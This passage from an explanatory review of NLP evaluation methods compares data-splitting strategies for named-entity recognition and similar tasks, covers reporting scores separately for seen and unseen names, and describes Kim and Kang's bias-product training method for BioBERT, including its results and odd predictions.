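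The choice of test data also changed which of two versions of the tagger scored higher. Removing the tagger's final layer lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets, or biased splits where that is not possible.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested both positions on a different task, dividing words into meaningful parts (such as "avocado" and "s") in 19 languages. They first set aside new test data, chosen either at random or to differ as much as possible from the rest, and then split the remaining data with each method.

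| New test data | Split of the remaining data | F1 on the split's own test set | F1 on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Very different | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Very different | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

*Average over 19 languages for the best of four models, from Liu and Dorr.*

Random splits accurately predicted scores on randomly drawn data but overestimated scores on very different data by 15 points, compared with eight points for adversarial splits. Random splits were also slightly better at predicting how the four models would rank. The ranking on a random split matched the ranking on random new data in 91.5% of cases and on very different data in 78.7%, compared with 90.3% and 75.8% for adversarial splits. Each word occurs only once in these datasets, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about repeated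 names.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Gorman and Bedrick want to know whether one system is reliably better than another on a given kind of text, while Søgaard and colleagues want to know how well a system will do on new text. Each kind of test data estimates something different:

| Test data | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Standard split | Performance on one fixed sample, for comparison with earlier systems |
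| Many random splits | Average performance on more text from the same source, and how stable a lead is |
| Entity-disjoint split | Performance when no name occurs in the training labels |
| Adversarial split | Performance on text unlike the training text |
| New sample | Performance on one particular other source or period |

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation and takes a more moderate position than Søgaard's earlier paper. It concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

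An adversarial split does not always lower scores much. In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) present a library of 31 splitting methods and try some of them on CoNLL-2003 with a simple classifier that had an F1 of 72.1 on random splits. Testing on the sentences least like the average one lowered F1 by 14.1 points, while a minimum cut lowered it by only 1.0. This cut linked sentences by similar meaning rather than by shared names, so it does not test Babl and colleagues' method.

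On film reviews, the same kind of split mostly separated short sentences from long ones. The two sets were easy to tell apart, but accuracy did not fall, because the classifier handled both lengths about equally well. Larson and Shah warn that with 31 methods to choose from, it is easy to pick a split that makes a model look worse or better than it is. They advise researchers to report results on the random split alongside those on any other.

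### Keeping the split and reporting more

Researchers can report separate scores for seen and unseen mentions without creating a new split. Babl and colleagues have published two versions of the test set for each of seven datasets, one with only the seen names labeled and one with only the unseen names, so others can score their systems on both.

Recall is the safest score for this purpose, because false alarms do not clearly belong to either group. Gupta adds that F1 mostly reflects the mix of true and false pairs. In the corporate benchmark, 97.3% of pairs with identical names are true pairs, compared with 10.2% of those that share only a distinctive word. A program that always answers yes would have an F1 of 98.6 on the first group and 18.5 on the second. Gupta therefore reports recall for each group. The best program found all of the true pairs with identical names, 49.9% of those that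 share a distinctive word and 4.2% of those that share none, a difference that a single score would not show.

Leaman and colleagues recommend measuring overlap in exact names and in concept identifiers before releasing a split. They also advise researchers to choose a benchmark whose overlap suits the claim they want to make. Published figures should include mention coverage, since Jaccard overlap alone made NCBI-disease look like a much stronger test of new concepts than it is.

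Checking for overlap at more than one level, such as identifiers and text, can reveal repeats that a single check misses. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), on translating mathematics into formal language, used training and test sets with no problem identifiers in common, but 298 of the 950 test items (31.4%) repeated the text of a training problem under a new identifier. The detection score was 0.961 on all items and 0.955 on the 652 without repeated text. The paper uses the lower score as its main result but reports both, so readers can see that the overlap made little difference.

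For an existing benchmark, separate reporting has advantages over a new split. The overall score remains comparable with earlier results, and the test set keeps its natural mix of common and rare names. Anyone who has an older system's saved output can calculate the separate scores without retraining the system.

The main weakness is that the unseen group can be small. NCBI-disease has only 165 test mentions with new concepts. At a recall of 84%, the margin of error is about six points either way, so modest differences between systems may be due to chance. The groups can also differ in their mix of entity types, which is a reason to report recall by type as well.

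A new benchmark can be designed so that neither the seen nor the unseen group is too small. Sarkar and colleagues selected 5,000 test verses that contain names found in no more than five verses of the whole text. These verses also contain common names, so although 73% of the distinct test names are unseen, they account for only about half of the mentions, which leaves plenty in each group to score separately. An entity-disjoint split makes the unseen group larger but leaves no seen mentions for comparison.

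### Training against word-label bias

Kim and Kang tried to correct the problem by changing how the model is trained. They had found that BioBERT made many of its errors on new names by giving individual words the tags they usually had in training. Their method, bias product, reduces how much a model learns from words whose tags are predictable.

For each word, the method first calculates *b*<sub>*k*</sub>, the share of its training occurrences that have tag *k*. The model gives its own probability *p*<sub>*k*</sub> for each tag. During training, the method multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

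combined probability of tag *k* = *p*<sub>*k*</sub>*b*<sub>*k*</sub> / (*p*<sub>B</sub>*b*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>I</sub>*b*<sub>I</sub> + *p*<sub>O</sub>*b*<sub>O</sub>)

Training then adjusts the model to maximize the combined probability of the correct tag. On new text, the model uses only its own probabilities.

In BC5CDR diseases, "encephalopathy" always has the tag B in training, so *b*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the other two shares are 0. The combined probability of B is then *p*<sub>B</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>, which is 1 whatever the model predicts, so the model learns nothing from tagging this word. Its predictions for the word depend instead on what it has learned from other words and contexts, and it is less likely to tag "encephalopathy" as the start of a name every time.

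Words with mixed tags still contribute to training. Suppose that "defects" is tagged I in 73% of its occurrences and O in the rest, and that the model gives each tag a probability of 50%. The combined probability is then 73% for I and 27% for O, so the model learns less than usual when I is correct and more than usual from the exceptions, where O is correct.

| Test set | Training | Precision | Known names | New synonyms | New concepts | F1 |
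|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | Normal | 86.7 | 95.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| NCBI-disease | Bias product | 85.0 | 94.2 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | Normal | 82.4 | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 84.3 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | Bias product | 80.4 | 92.3 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 83.3 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | Normal | 92.1 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 92.6 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | Bias product | 91.2 | 97.1 | 82.8 | 88.2 | 92.1 |

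*BioBERT's results in percent, from Kim and Kang. The three columns after precision give recall.*

On NCBI-disease, recall on new concepts rises from 84.1% to 86.1%, while F1 falls from 88.6 to 87.5. The gain in recall is only about three of the 165 mentions, but for both BioBERT and BERT, recall rises on new synonyms and new concepts in all three test sets and falls on known names. BioBERT's overall recall hardly changes, so most of its loss in F1 comes from lower precision.

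Clean F1, which combines recall on unseen mentions with precision on the whole test set, gives a rough estimate of performance on text where every name is new. Bias product changes BioBERT's clean F1 by less than 0.2 points on each test set, so even on such text the extra names it finds are roughly offset by extra false alarms. The method is therefore most useful when missing a name is worse than a false alarm, for example when a person will check the output.

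Reducing the influence of word tags also helped with all eight of the rare diseases that Kim and Kang had chosen because BioBERT missed their names. Recall rose from 71.1% to 90.0% for "precocious puberty" and from 29.0% to 34.6% for "PMM2-CDG". The method does little for a name whose form is unlike the training names, such as "COVID-19". Recall for that name rose only from 45.7% to 47.3%, while shortening it to "COVID" raised recall by 40 points.

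The method also causes some odd predictions. Kim and Kang examined 100 cases in BC5CDR diseases that normal BioBERT got right and the debiased version got wrong. They classed 23 as abnormal:

- In 15 cases, the prediction was not a noun phrase. One was the incomplete phrase "Loss of", and another was the adjective "infarcted".
- In five, the model left out a typical part of a name, such as "syndrome" in "Takotsubo syndrome".
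- In three, it included punctuation, such as the comma after "sarcomas".

The formula suggests why "infarcted" became a problem. The word always has the tag O in the training set, so the model learns nothing from those examples, not even that the word is not a disease name. The method therefore removes useful regularities along with misleading ones.

Other training methods may lower benchmark scores less than bias product does. When Ghaddar and colleagues made names less reliable as clues during training, BERT's score on CoNLL-2003 hardly changed. They measured the benefit on familiar names with unusual types rather than on new names, so their result is not directly comparable with the one for bias product.

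Researchers also need suitable test data for such a method, because a standard test set with mostly seen mentions can hide a gain on new names. *MINER* (2022) introduced a training method for names outside the training vocabulary, and its evaluation included more suitable data, such as WNUT 2017 and versions of CoNLL-2003 with misspelled or replaced test names.
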